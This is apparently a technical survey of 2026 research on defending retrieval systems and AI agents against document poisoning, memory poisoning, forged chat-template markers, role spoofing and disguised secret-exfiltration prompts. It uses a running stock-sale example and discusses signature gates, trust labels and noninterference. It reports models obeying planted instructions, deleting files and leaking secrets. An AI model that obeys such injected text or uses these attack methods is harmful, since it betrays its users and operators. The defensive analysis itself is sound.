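In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) built a system that checks documents before admitting them to government question-answering systems. A document's signature covers its source, time of issue and a hash of its text. The software strips invisible characters before hashing and rejects any document that loses more than 20% of its length as a result. It then ranks the remaining documents by a score multiplied by a trust value, which ranges from 1.0 for statutes to 0.1 for unsigned material.

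Signatures can't stop an insider who is entitled to sign, so another layer compares each new document's embedding with those already in the archive. It flags a document if it covers the same topic as an official one but isn't nearly identical to it, if too few similar documents support it, or if its embedding is far from those of other documents on its topic.

The test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents divided among five levels of attacker. At a sixth level, an insider changed single numbers in 20 documents already in the archive. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded.

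| Attacker | No defence | Signatures and text cleaning only | Comparison checks only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forger with an invalid signature | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Author of hidden text in a document | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who edits existing documents | not reported | not reported | not reported | 17.5 |

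As the cryptography implies, signatures stopped all attackers who couldn't sign and made no difference against those who could. Patil simulated the signatures with a shared-key MAC, which is acceptable here because none of the attacks tried to break the cryptography.

The zero success rates for insider attacks come entirely from the comparison checks, and there are reasons to doubt them. At least 87% of the attacks at each of the first five levels failed even with no defence, so the attacks were weak. The rates also stayed at zero at every threshold Patil tried, including a setting that ignored trust in the ranking, which suggests that the test was too easy to distinguish a good configuration from a bad one.

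Patil also reports no false alarms, but apparently none of the new documents in the test were genuine. A rule that flags any document on the same topic as an official one, unless the two are nearly identical, would presumably flag many genuine updates.

A later version of the paper confirms the doubt about insiders. Patil tested embedding-based checks on 430 attacks that altered numbers in documents from the US tax authority, and 81.6% got through. An embedding mostly captures a text's topic, so raising a tax allowance from $15,000 to $15,500 barely changes the embedding. The new version's check instead extracts the numbers and compares them with other sources. It stopped all 430 attacks, but when Patil wrote the false numbers in ways meant to evade extraction, 30.9% of 139 attempts succeeded.

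A test set built by a defence's author can therefore show that the software works as designed against the attacks he had in mind. Patil gives 1.9% as the upper limit on the true success rate for each measured rate of zero, but that limit allows only for chance in the sample of questions, not for attacks he hadn't thought of.

A failure an author reports in his own system is stronger evidence, and the 17.5% for edited documents is the most useful number in the table. The gate checked documents only on arrival, and the comparison checks skipped anything already in the archive, so nothing examined the edits. Hashing each passage again before use, as in step 5 above, would expose the edits, but Patil only proposes this and reports no test of it. An insider who can sign the edited version and update its stored hash would still get through, unless changes need a second person's approval.

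Patil also offers a bound for attackers who can't sign. If p is the share of documents with valid signatures, then

success with the gate ≤ (1 − p) × success without it.

This is too optimistic in suggesting that signing 90% of an archive removes 90% of the risk. A gate that rejects every unsigned new document stops these attackers from adding anything, whatever p is. If it makes exceptions, an attacker can use them, and signatures on most of the other documents don't make his one well-targeted article any less relevant.

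### Trust by channel in an agent's memory

Agents that store notes between sessions face the same problem for longer, because a false statement stored once can reappear in every later session. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this on Aegis, an open-source memory store that his own company develops.

Aegis assigns trust to text based on the channel it comes through. Text from the user counts as internal, with a trust value of 0.7, while web pages and tool results count as untrusted, with a value of 0. A program that writes to the memory can label its text as less trusted than itself but never as more trusted. The label does not indicate whether the text is true.

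Karunanidhi used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which a system answers questions about long chat histories. For each question, he had a model write three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary conversational language. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

Aegis also screens new memories for suspicious content. The screening rejected none of the 360 false memories, as one would expect from a filter that judges each item by its text alone. In a separate test, it caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in tool results.

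Only the ranking by trust remained. At the default weights, which are the lower ones in the Harrow table, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity score is more than 0.175 higher. The planted memories were worded like the questions, so their scores were 0.32 higher on average. Accuracy was 31.7%, not statistically different from accuracy with no defence. Karunanidhi calls this a negative result about his own product and points out that the margin was easy to calculate before anyone chose the weights.

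The higher trust weight raised accuracy to 47.5%, and two further tests showed how it did so. In one, about a fifth of the stored text was harmless, contained no answers, and came from untrusted channels. The other involved no attack, but the conversations containing the true answers had arrived through untrusted channels.

| What the untrusted channels supplied | Correct answers, trust ignored | Correct answers, higher trust weight |
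|---|---|---|
| False memories only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and harmless text without answers | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates how well the defence works, because removing the harmless text also removed distractions. In the last test, no memory containing an answer reached the model on any of the 120 questions. The model mostly output some form of "I don't know", which is safer than a false answer, but the memory was nearly useless.

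Karunanidhi describes the higher weight as exclusion disguised as ranking, but in his results it removed all the genuine answers from untrusted channels and only some of the planted memories. With trust ignored, all three memories planted for each question entered the context, filling 20% of it. With the higher weight, an average of about 1.3 of the three still entered, filling 8.8%. The likely reason is that the attacker wrote to match the question, while the honest conversations took place without anyone knowing what the question would be. If so, a trust penalty can reduce retrieval from honest untrusted sources more than from the attacker.

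These results come from one memory store and one search model, and a different search model would give different similarities. The attacker also made only one attempt at each false memory and didn't try to improve its ranking, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

### Material that bypasses the gate

Checking items protects only the routes where the check is applied. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) found an unchecked route into the prompt in LightRAG, an open-source retrieval system. LightRAG stores passages and also uses a language model to extract a graph of the things the documents mention and the relations between them. It writes a description of each thing and relation, often merged from several documents, and puts these descriptions into the prompt with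 the passages.

He loaded the system with UK building guidance and planted five false documents for each of 72 questions. The defence used a list of approved documents and their hashes. It gave passages from listed documents a high trust score and scored all other passages too low to be included in the context.

The list cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised correct answers on the targeted questions from 42% to 86%. Searches still returned planted passages, about 55 per question in a related run, but none reached the model.

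In the few attacks that still succeeded, the answers cited no planted passage. For two such questions, He recorded everything the model received. The false claim always appeared in the graph descriptions and never in the passages. LightRAG had extracted it from the planted documents while building the index, and the descriptions don't include which document they came from. In the Harrow case, the software could drop every passage from a planted page and still give the model a company description that mentions a default.

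Another experiment shows the same leak with a genuine document. He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance without putting it on the approved list and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it was not in the archive.

The list didn't really exclude unapproved documents, which is why using it appeared to have no downside. Of the 16 questions for which the amendment had distinctive wording, that wording reached the prompt through graph descriptions in 14, and never through passages.

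The remedy is to check documents before indexing, so that the system extracts nothing from unapproved ones. A system that filters only at search time would need to record the sources of every description. This is awkward when a description combines several documents, because one planted page could make a description of Harrow count as untrusted even if it draws mostly on the agency's reports.

The thesis also gives a reason to distrust reports of perfect defences that omit the refusal rate. The full system added a check of each sentence in the answer against its cited source, and no attack succeeded. But the system refused about 80% of the targeted questions and answered only 17% of them correctly, fewer than with no defence.

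Memory and tool results are also separate routes into the context. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested software that checks the signature on each record before the model sees it and checks each file deletion before it runs. The software rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, repeated or unsigned. Leong says this tests whether the code works, not whether it resists an attacker who adapts. This version of the paper corrects the headline results of the first.

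Removing unsigned content before the model reads it appears to help. Leong ran four scenarios on 37 models in which an attacker tried over several turns to get files deleted. On average, the models ordered the deletion in 45.2% of trials, but in 2.5% when the software replaced unsigned content with a notice.

The check failed when a party had valid credentials, as in RAGShield. In 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid permission token got the agent to delete files that the token covered. The software never allowed deletions outside the token's scope, which limited the damage, but it did not check whether a deletion was wanted.

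Signing memory records doesn't stop a forged tool result, because the result reaches the model without passing through the memory. The operator therefore has to list every route into the prompt, including search results, live feeds, tool results, stored memories, metadata fields and generated summaries, and put a check on each. Leaving even one route unchecked can defeat the checks on the others, because an attacker who can write to that route will use it.

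Untrusted text can also pass from one route to another. An agent that reads a planted page may write a note about Harrow's default and later retrieve it from memory as its own work. Karunanidhi cites researcher Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can launder untrusted text this way, so a note needs to inherit the lowest trust level of anything the agent read while writing it.

An attacker can also edit passages after the search has chosen them and before the software builds the prompt, for instance by taking over a cache. Fasolino (2026) studied this attack in *In RAG We Trust?*, testing a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 37 distinct factual questions with three passages each. The test used simple rules to change a name or a number in the passages, or to insert a negation.

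When one passage was altered, the model failed on 35.7% of the questions it had answered correctly from clean text. It failed on 54.0% with two altered passages and 72.0% with three. When a rule found nothing to change, the model read clean text and failed on 0.4%. These figures replace an earlier version whose baseline was meant to be clean but contained an altered passage. They are rough because there were so few questions, and the 72.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%.

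With all three passages altered, the model repeated a false value in 15% of its responses and declined to answer in 63%. Tampering at this stage therefore denied the user an answer more often than it produced a false one the attacker had chosen, at least with this model and these crude edits.

All the earlier checks could have passed in Fasolino's setting, because the news text was still genuine when the search returned it. The final hash comparison has to come after the last program that can change the text. If a cache sits between that comparison and the model, whoever controls the cache can still change the text.

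In the same study, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from memory when it was given no passages. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it declined to answer every time. A gate that blocks the relevant items and leaves only off-topic ones may therefore stop the model from answering. In the Harrow case, the agent would not sell if it gave no answer.

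### New reports and old versions

An admission gate can block genuine documents that nobody has registered yet. He's amendment shows how much this can hurt accuracy. Without the amendment in the archive, the system correctly answered 3 of the 20 questions that depended on it. A gate that actually kept the amendment out would presumably have left the score near that level until someone added the document to the list.

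The caution is justified because fake amendments can mislead the model. In a test with three invented notices, each announcing a 2026 change to one rule, all 18 answers repeated the invented value and said that it had replaced the old one. Most of the answers also gave the correct value, but as the superseded rule.

How long a genuine report waits depends on what the operator registers. If the operator registers document hashes, each document must be approved individually, which works for building rules that change a few times a year but is too slow for news. If the operator registers the agency's signing key instead, the software can admit each new report as soon as it verifies the signature.

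The check still excludes sources that the operator hasn't registered. The first report of Harrow's default might come from a local newspaper near its main depot, or from a lender's website. The operator can't properly vet an unfamiliar publisher in the few minutes that matter. If the operator lets urgent reports skip the check, the attacker will make spoofed reports look urgent to get them through.

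Karunanidhi's results suggest that a system can't answer questions whose evidence arrives through an untrusted channel. If 10% of the necessary evidence comes that way, the system loses about 10% of the questions it could have answered. Nobody has measured that share for live news, but it is probably highest for small companies like Harrow, whose news big agencies may report late or not at all.

Having publishers register everything would also help, but Patil notes that most US government documents have no signing system, although those in the Federal Register do. For unsigned official documents, he proposes accepting weaker evidence but capping the trust score at a lower level. A document fetched over TLS from the right address can score at most 0.5, one with a stored hash 0.6, and one supported by several official sources 0.8. He designed these levels but didn't build them, and they have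 the same weakness as ranking.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context untrusted items may fill, instead of lowering their scores. Untrusted evidence would always have some chance of reaching the model, but could never fill the whole context. He hasn't built this, and it looks unpromising against planted news. Zhang and Stadie's simple forecaster followed a single fabricated story among five passages, so a limit of one untrusted item in five would let that attack through.

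A safer option is to treat a report from an unregistered source like any other rejected report, keeping it out of the agent's context and telling the owner. He then loses the speed he wanted from an agent, but only for news from sources he hasn't approved.

An admission gate also has to remove documents it once accepted. Suppose the agency reports Harrow's default at 9:00 and corrects itself at 9:04. Both reports are recent and have valid signatures. A search for news of a default may well return only the mistaken one, since it matches the query better. Unless the software marks the 9:00 report as superseded, the agent can sell based on a claim that its source has already withdrawn.

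*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document store in which a named person approves each version and agents can access only the current approved one. A chain of hashes over each document's history exposes later changes to the record but doesn't prevent them.

In a test with outdated versions in the archive, the store passed 29 of 30 questions (97%), compared with 27 or 28 (90% to 93%) for ordinary keyword search. The people who built the store reported this comparison, and a difference of one or two questions can't establish a general advantage. The stronger reason to exclude old versions is that a document can't mislead the model if the search can't return it.

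The latest version of a document isn't always in force yet. He asked about rules 18 days before some amendments took effect. With each of two larger archives that contained the amendments, the system presented a future rule as current on one of five questions. The record therefore needs a document's effective date as well as its issue date, and ordinary code should compare both with the current date.

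Because eligibility changes over time, an operator investigating a bad trade needs to know which versions the agent read at the time. Repeating the search may not recover them. When Sulpovar and colleagues ran the same 50 queries repeatedly on an unchanged archive of 1,060 documents, an embedding search with realistic settings returned different documents for 80% of the queries. The retrieval log therefore has to include the version and hash of every passage.

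## Marking trusted text so that the model itself can tell

An admission gate keeps an untrusted report out of the prompt, but many agents have to read untrusted text to be useful. An assistant that summarises email must read mail from strangers, and the owner of the Harrow shares may want to know what an unregistered local newspaper is reporting. In these systems, the software can pass each item to the model with a correct label of its origin, but the label helps only if the model acts on it.

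A model that respects the label should refuse instructions from a low-trust source and give less weight to that source's claims. Most tests measure only whether the model refuses the instructions.

Developers have tried training models to rank their sources, building the text's origin into models' internal computation, and instructing models to trust only labels that the software wrote.

### How a chat template marks each message

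Chat models already receive an origin label with every message. A chat template, the set of formatting rules that turns a conversation into one stream of tokens, opens each message with a marker and a role name, such as "user" or "tool", and closes it with another marker. These markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that only the software should be able to produce. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result, so a model must be able to detect where each message starts.

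An attacker can type the characters of a marker into a web page. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, can then encode them as the single reserved token or as several ordinary ones. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that both versions decode to the same text, so a log doesn't show which one the model received. The paper reports that vLLM, a common program for running models, passes a marker inside a tool result to the model as the reserved token, so the attacker's page then contains a genuine message boundary.

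The researchers measured the effect of marker encoding with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a tool of the attacker's choosing. They changed only the encoding, not the text. Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens splits it and lengthens the prompt, so they added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the comparison prompts. Encoding the markers this way cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open model families. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged message from its wording while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points.

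Ordinary encoding is therefore well worth switching on, but its standard setting covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models. In 33 of them, the setting misses the markers around tool results, where a news report would arrive. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens whose internal representation is close to a marker's, and such tokens exist in three of the four families.

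### Role spoofing

A model can mistake imitation markers for real ones even when the tokenizer works perfectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested tool results containing text that seems to end the result and begin a new user message, an attack it calls role spoofing. This resembles agent data injection, in which a model misreads a stranger's text as a trusted field, but here the attacker gains the user's authority to give instructions.

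Their simple test has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating. In each, the agent reads one tool result and then takes one action. The user's task and the attacker's task come from the same pool, so the attacker's request often differs from a legitimate one only in who made it. The attack succeeded in every trial on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8% of trials on Claude Sonnet 5, in 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

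In AgentDojo's office tasks, the researchers compared how often models carried out planted requests and the same requests from the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the user's requests and 29.7% of the planted ones, so it apparently didn't distinguish between them. Across six models, planted requests succeeded 63% to 104% as often as real ones. The figure was 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had looked the most resistant in the simple test.

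These tests favor the attacker by letting him insert any characters. With AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, planted requests succeeded 83% to 84% as often as real ones on both models.

Going back to the last real marker and reading the role name after it reliably identifies the sender. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer model could follow this rule. But in ordinary training conversations, the writing style, layout and real markers all point to the same sender, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. Style alone rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the model failed on fake markers, while style misled GPT-5.4 more often.

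This makes training against known attacks fragile. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B to identify which messages came from tools, and tested both on attacks they hadn't seen. The version trained against misleading style got all the style cases right, but only 36.2% of cases with unfamiliar fake markers and none with imitations of Qwen's own markers. The version trained against fake markers got all the marker cases right and none of the style cases. Training on both might fix both weaknesses, though an attacker could then look for a cue that neither kind of training covered.

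The proposed mitigation is a detector for cases where the model misidentifies the source of a message. The software always has a record of the real sender, so it only needs to find out which sender the model has inferred. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the model's internal values at each token and using it to predict whether the token belongs to a tool result. If the probe classifies a token in a tool result as part of another kind of message, the software raises an alarm. The best probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks in them.

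On two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, discarding everything the probe flagged would block over 99% of the spoofing attempts that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on 2,156 clean conversations. But this assumes an alarm threshold that suits the test data, and an operator would have to set one in advance. The operator would also need access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial model don't usually have.

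All of these figures concern whether the model obeys injected instructions. The probe doesn't detect false facts or injected instructions that don't impersonate anyone, because neither makes the model misidentify who sent the text.

### Training a model to rank its sources

SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions that arrive in a separate input channel for untrusted data. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether SecAlign protects an agent that holds a secret and reads a hostile web page. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the secret to an outside address or revealed it in its reply.

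The researchers first showed how much the wording of an attack matters. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten openly worded types of attack. When the page presented the secret as a routine part of the task, such as a required field or a checksum, the model leaked it in 40% of trials, and in every trial with two of the wordings. The researchers also wrote thirteen new pages around other pretexts, but none of them worked in 130 trials.

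They then gave the disguised attacks to an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B. The agent leaked the secret in 21.2% of trials when the page was mixed in with everything else, 38.8% when it arrived in its own channel, and 32.5% when SecAlign's training was added. Rahman and Kim warn against ranking the three setups by these figures, since each comes from a single run. The warning is sensible, but they overstate the noise. They report a difference of about 13 points between two identical GPT-4o runs, but the counts they give (51 and 64 leaks, each in 160 trials) differ by about 8 points. Neither separate channels nor training came close to stopping the attack.

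On a standard injection that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, the unprotected model complied in all 20 trials and the SecAlign version in none, so a faulty installation doesn't explain the result. SecAlign's training covered instructions in text but not tool use, which suggests that its protection didn't carry over to this setting. Leaks fell to zero when the researchers split the agent so that the part choosing actions never saw the page, but in that design a separate program enforces the protection.

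Some of the disguises resemble false facts, because they state that a tool requires a certain field. But the test counted only leaks, so it doesn't show whether the training makes a model more sceptical of news. There is little reason to expect that it would, because the training teaches a model to treat untrusted text as data, and a model can treat a false report of a default as data and still believe it.

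### Building origin into the computation

Ordinary chat models have to work out a token's origin from the markers around it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a Provenance-Aware Transformer, which instead receives a ring number for the origin of every token: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's messages and other permitted text, and 3 for untrusted outside text. The software supplies this number separately from the text, so nothing an attacker types can change it.

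The design uses the number in two places. A transformer begins by turning each token t into a list of numbers, its embedding. The new design adds a second list, the origin embedding, which depends only on the token's ring r:

x(i) = E_token[t(i)] + α × E_origin[r(i)].

Here i is the token's position, and α sets how strongly origin counts. It starts at 0.1, and training adjusts it.

The second place is attention, the step that determines how much each position draws on the earlier ones. The model computes a query list q and a key list k at each position, and scores positions i and j by how well the query at i matches the key at j. The new design adds a term B that depends only on the two rings:

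score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + B[r(i), r(j)],

where d is the length of the lists. Before the second stage of training, B is zero except in two cases. When the model's own output or the user's text draws on ring 3, B is −δ, where δ is large. The model exponentiates the scores to get its attention weights, so subtracting δ multiplies a weight by e^(−δ) before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. The paper doesn't give δ, but if it were 10, untrusted text would start with about 1/22,000 of its usual weight.

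Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples with ring numbers attached, so that the model gets used to the new parts. Two penalties shape the origin embeddings e0 (operator) and e2 (user):

direction penalty = [cosine of the angle between e0 and e2]²

length penalty = max(0, length of e2 − length of e0 + m).

The first pushes the two embeddings towards a right angle, and the second pushes the operator's embedding to be longer than the user's by at least a margin m. The next stage, alignment training, uses 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contain a planted instruction in ring 3. The model learns to give the answer it would have given without the planted instruction.

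Zhang and colleagues added the design to four open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded on the largest test set of a kind the models hadn't seen in training.

| Model | Unmodified | Alignment training without rings | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
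| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

They also ran two attacks adapted to the defence, which used full access to Llama 3's weights to optimise the planted text over 2,000 steps. The defence cut the success rate of one attack from 50.7% to 1.4%, and of the other from 48.4% to 1.6%. (The paper's text gives 0.9% for the second attack, but its table gives 1.6%.) Most of the protection comes from the attention term. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished models, attack success rates on the unfamiliar test sets rose to between 12% and 98%.

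However, the training data makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Only the planted words are in ring 3, while the genuine text around them is in ring 2, so the label identifies the attack. Real software can record that a page came from the web but can't tell which sentence on it is hostile, so it would put the whole page in ring 3. The researchers acknowledge that their design then suppresses legitimate content too. Their test of general usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because it used 805 open-ended requests rather than questions about untrusted documents. On those requests, the full design won between 43% and 61% of comparisons with the unmodified models.

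All the reported attacks, including a test with harmful requests, are instructions. But if the design works as described, it should also weaken facts in untrusted text, true and false equally, because the model can barely read them. For the Harrow agent, this amounts to an admission gate inside the model. An operator could get much the same effect without retraining by leaving ring 3 text out of the prompt. Milder suppression might let a model use untrusted facts with caution, but Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

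### Instructing the model to trust an envelope

The simplest approach uses only the prompt. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Their framework wraps every incoming message in an envelope that gives the sender, channel and time. The agents are instructed to trust only the envelope for a message's origin and authority, and to ignore anything inside the message that looks like metadata. This responds to an earlier experiment in which an outsider took over an agent by changing his display name to the owner's.

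Maiti reports no attack success rates for the envelope, and says the defence layer it belongs to is the most brittle of the system's four because that layer relies on the model to follow instructions. The paper describes the envelope as cryptographically structured, but the framework, not the model, would have to perform any cryptographic check.

The exact wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In one of Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 32% of disguised attacks when told to keep it confidential, and in 38% with no such instruction. With a longer instruction that listed forbidden actions and banned sending the secret "in any form", it leaked the secret in none of 120 trials. Without those three words, the leak rate was 49%. An operator would have trouble predicting these results from the instructions.

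*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines an envelope with two other measures. First, the model rewrites each lower-trust text as plain statements, removing any commands. The software then puts each text in an envelope, a block marked with its trust level and a random string that changes with every request, so an attacker can't forge the block's boundary. The prompt tells the model to obey only the operator's block and to prefer retrieved documents to web pages when they conflict. Ordinary code chooses the task and decides whether to allow any outside action.

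The proof covers only this last part. The code gives any combination of inputs the lowest trust level among them,

trust(a, b) = min[trust(a), trust(b)],

and authorises an action only if the inputs that control it reach a set level. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a lower-trust source changed the task or authorised an action. Since adding an input can never raise the minimum, the result extends to any number of inputs. It assumes that the software has assigned the trust levels correctly.

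The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. In one failure, the operator wanted a summary of how two characters were related, but the model followed a planted instruction and wrote a haiku. Shkolnikov measured how often such failures happen with Gemma 4 26B on material kept out of the tuning, and compared the results with those from an ordinary prompt that joined all the texts together.

| What the test measured | Orders or facts | Ordinary prompt | Full system |
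|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions resisted | Orders | 27% | 94% |
| Higher-trust source followed in a conflict (40 cases) | Facts | 52% | 100% |
| Planted false claims resisted | Facts | 67% | 82% |
| Facts found only on the web credited to the web (25 cases) | Facts | 0% | 92% |
| Ordinary tasks done correctly (30 cases) | Neither | 77% | 73% |

The main result is the rise from 27% to 94%. The paper calls each failure a "leak", meaning that the model followed the planted instruction in its answer, whether or not it revealed a secret. When another model adapted its attacks to the defence, the system resisted in 87% of 30 scenarios. The defence seems to affect ordinary work only slightly, since the drop from 77% to 73% is one task out of 30.

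Each of the 40 conflicts consists of two contradictory reports from sources of different standing, a case the earlier experiments on source labels left out. When all the text was joined together, the model followed the better source about half the time, as it would by guessing. With labels and an explicit ranking, it did so every time. A simple word check confirmed 80% of these answers, and a judging model confirmed the rest. This single-author preprint tests only one model, but it suggests that a model can use source labels to choose between facts when the prompt contains exact instructions for doing so.

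If the news agency reports that Harrow has paid its lenders and a web page says that it has defaulted, a system like this would probably follow the agency. A spoofed breaking story is harder to handle because it usually doesn't contradict any other source. The rewriting step removes commands but keeps anything that looks like a fact. The prompt tells the model to leave out checkable claims that don't serve the request, but never to judge whether a claim is true, and a report of a default is what the owner asked about. The gain on planted false claims, from 67% to 82%, is too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

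The model might write that "a web source" reports a default, which would warn a human reader, but the owner wants the agent to sell without waiting for him. In Shkolnikov's design the model's answer can't trigger an action, so the agent couldn't sell on any news report, even a true one. If the owner added a program that sold whenever the answer mentioned a default, a false report could cause a sale without breaking any rule that the proof covers.

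## Tracking where data came from up to the decision

When a program sells because a model's answer mentions a default, it acts on a claim without a record of its source. The model read the claim on an unregistered web page and repeated it as its own answer. A decision gate keeps a record of the source. The model may still read the page, but the software tracks which inputs could have affected each value and blocks any action that untrusted input could have determined.

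### Labels that follow each value

A simple decision gate works as follows.

1. When a value arrives, the software gives it an integrity label: 1 if it has verified the source, 0 if it hasn't. A signed price from the stock exchange gets 1, and a figure from an unsigned web report gets 0.
2. When the program computes a new value from others, the new value takes the lowest of their labels:

   label of f(x1, ..., xn) = min[label(x1), ..., label(xn)].

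3. Each action has a required label. Before carrying out the action, the gate checks every value that determines it and refuses if any label is too low.

Shkolnikov's system combined trust levels in the same way, but the idea is much older. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects it to an integrity model K. J. Biba published in 1977. In that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no program may write to anything above its own level.

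The gate works only if every route to the action passes through it. If the agent can also log in to the broker's website, it can sell Harrow shares without any check, so only the gate should hold the brokerage password.

The initial labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. A user who pastes a planted article into a request therefore gives it a trusted label.

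### The Harrow sale, with and without a gate

Suppose the owner's rule is to sell Harrow if the price has fallen by more than 5% since yesterday's close. The exchange's signed price is down 1%, but an unsigned report puts the fall at 12%. A program that averages the two gets

(−1% − 12%) / 2 = −6.5%

and sells. With labels, the signed figure has a 1 and the report has a 0, so the average has a 0. A sale requires a 1, so the gate refuses and the owner keeps his shares.

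Refusing the average has a drawback, however. Suppose the signed price is down 7% and an attacker wants to prevent the sale. The attacker can publish any figure, because once the program averages it in, the result is untrusted and the gate blocks the sale. It is better to calculate the decision from the signed price alone. The table compares the three programs.

| Signed price | Unsigned report | Average | Averaging, no gate | Averaging, with gate | Signed price alone |
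|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | −12% | −6.5% | Sells | Holds | Holds |
| −7% | None | −7% | Sells | Sells | Sells |
| −7% | +3% | −2% | Holds | Holds | Sells |
| −7% | −12% | −9.5% | Sells | Holds | Sells |

In the last row, the unsigned report supports the sale and still prevents it if the program averages before the gate checks.

None of this protects an owner who reads the report and makes the sale himself. Narisetty and colleagues point out that gates on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

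### Noninterference

Write T for the trusted inputs, U for everything an outsider can write, and D for the decision to protect. The decision has the property of noninterference if

D(T, U) = D(T, U′) for every T, U and U′.

In words, if two contexts agree on all trusted inputs, the decision must be the same, whatever else they contain.

The averaging program without a gate fails this test. With the signed price at −1%, changing the report from −12% to 0% changes the decision from selling to holding. Adding the gate fixes that case, but the program still fails when the signed price is −7%, because a report can stop the sale. The program that uses only the signed price passes because it doesn't use U.

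Noninterference covers every text an attacker might write, so no number of failed attacks can prove it. Proving it requires showing from the program's structure that no path leads from U to D. Noninterference also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a program that never sells anything satisfies it.

A single model call that reads both trusted and untrusted text breaks noninterference unless the software labels its output untrusted. Suppose the prompt contains the signed price, the unsigned report, and an instruction to output the signed figure. The model correctly outputs −1%. But any token in the prompt can affect the output, and a differently worded report might have made it −12%. If the software labels the output trusted because the instruction mentioned only the signed figure, the unsigned report can influence the decision to sell.

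The output must therefore get a 0 even when it happens to be right. Once an agent has read one web page, it can no longer supply a trusted number. Ordinary code can still do so by reading the price from the signed record and passing it straight to the owner's rule, without sending it through the model.

### An authentic price that causes the wrong sale

Untrusted text can also affect a decision by choosing which trusted value the program uses. Suppose the exchange has signed three Harrow prices: 99 now, 100 at yesterday's close, and 110 at a close three months ago. An unsigned report claims that yesterday's close was a data error and that the last reliable one is three months old. The agent believes it and asks for the older record. The software calculates

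99 / 110 − 1 = −10%

and sells, although the price has fallen by only 1% since yesterday.

Both prices in this calculation are authentic and belong to Harrow, and the arithmetic is correct, so checking the signatures and the company identifier would not catch the problem. An age limit might not either, since a price used for comparison is supposed to be old. Noninterference still fails, because a different report would have led the agent to fetch a different record and decide to hold.

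The label of a fetched value must therefore include the label of whatever chose it. If the software uses key k to fetch a record from a collection R, then

label of the result = min[label of R[k], label(k)].

In this case the key is a date from a model that had read unsigned text, so the result gets a 0 and the gate refuses the sale. If the owner's rule fixes the comparison at yesterday's close, the key gets a 1 and the program holds.

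Branches in a program create the same problem. Consider the line "if the report mentions a default, sell 200 Harrow shares". The company and the number of shares both come from the owner, so every value in the order is trusted, but the report decides whether the order happens. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, handle this with an extra label, pc, for the conditions that led the program to its current step:

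label of a step = min[pc, label(x1), ..., label(xn)].

Inside a branch, pc is no higher than the label of the branch's condition. Their software applies this to both branches because it checks the program before running it, when either branch could still run. Security researchers call the condition's influence on what happens in a branch an implicit flow, while copying or calculating with a value is an explicit flow. A system that tracks only explicit flows would let the line above sell the shares.

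### Planning before reading

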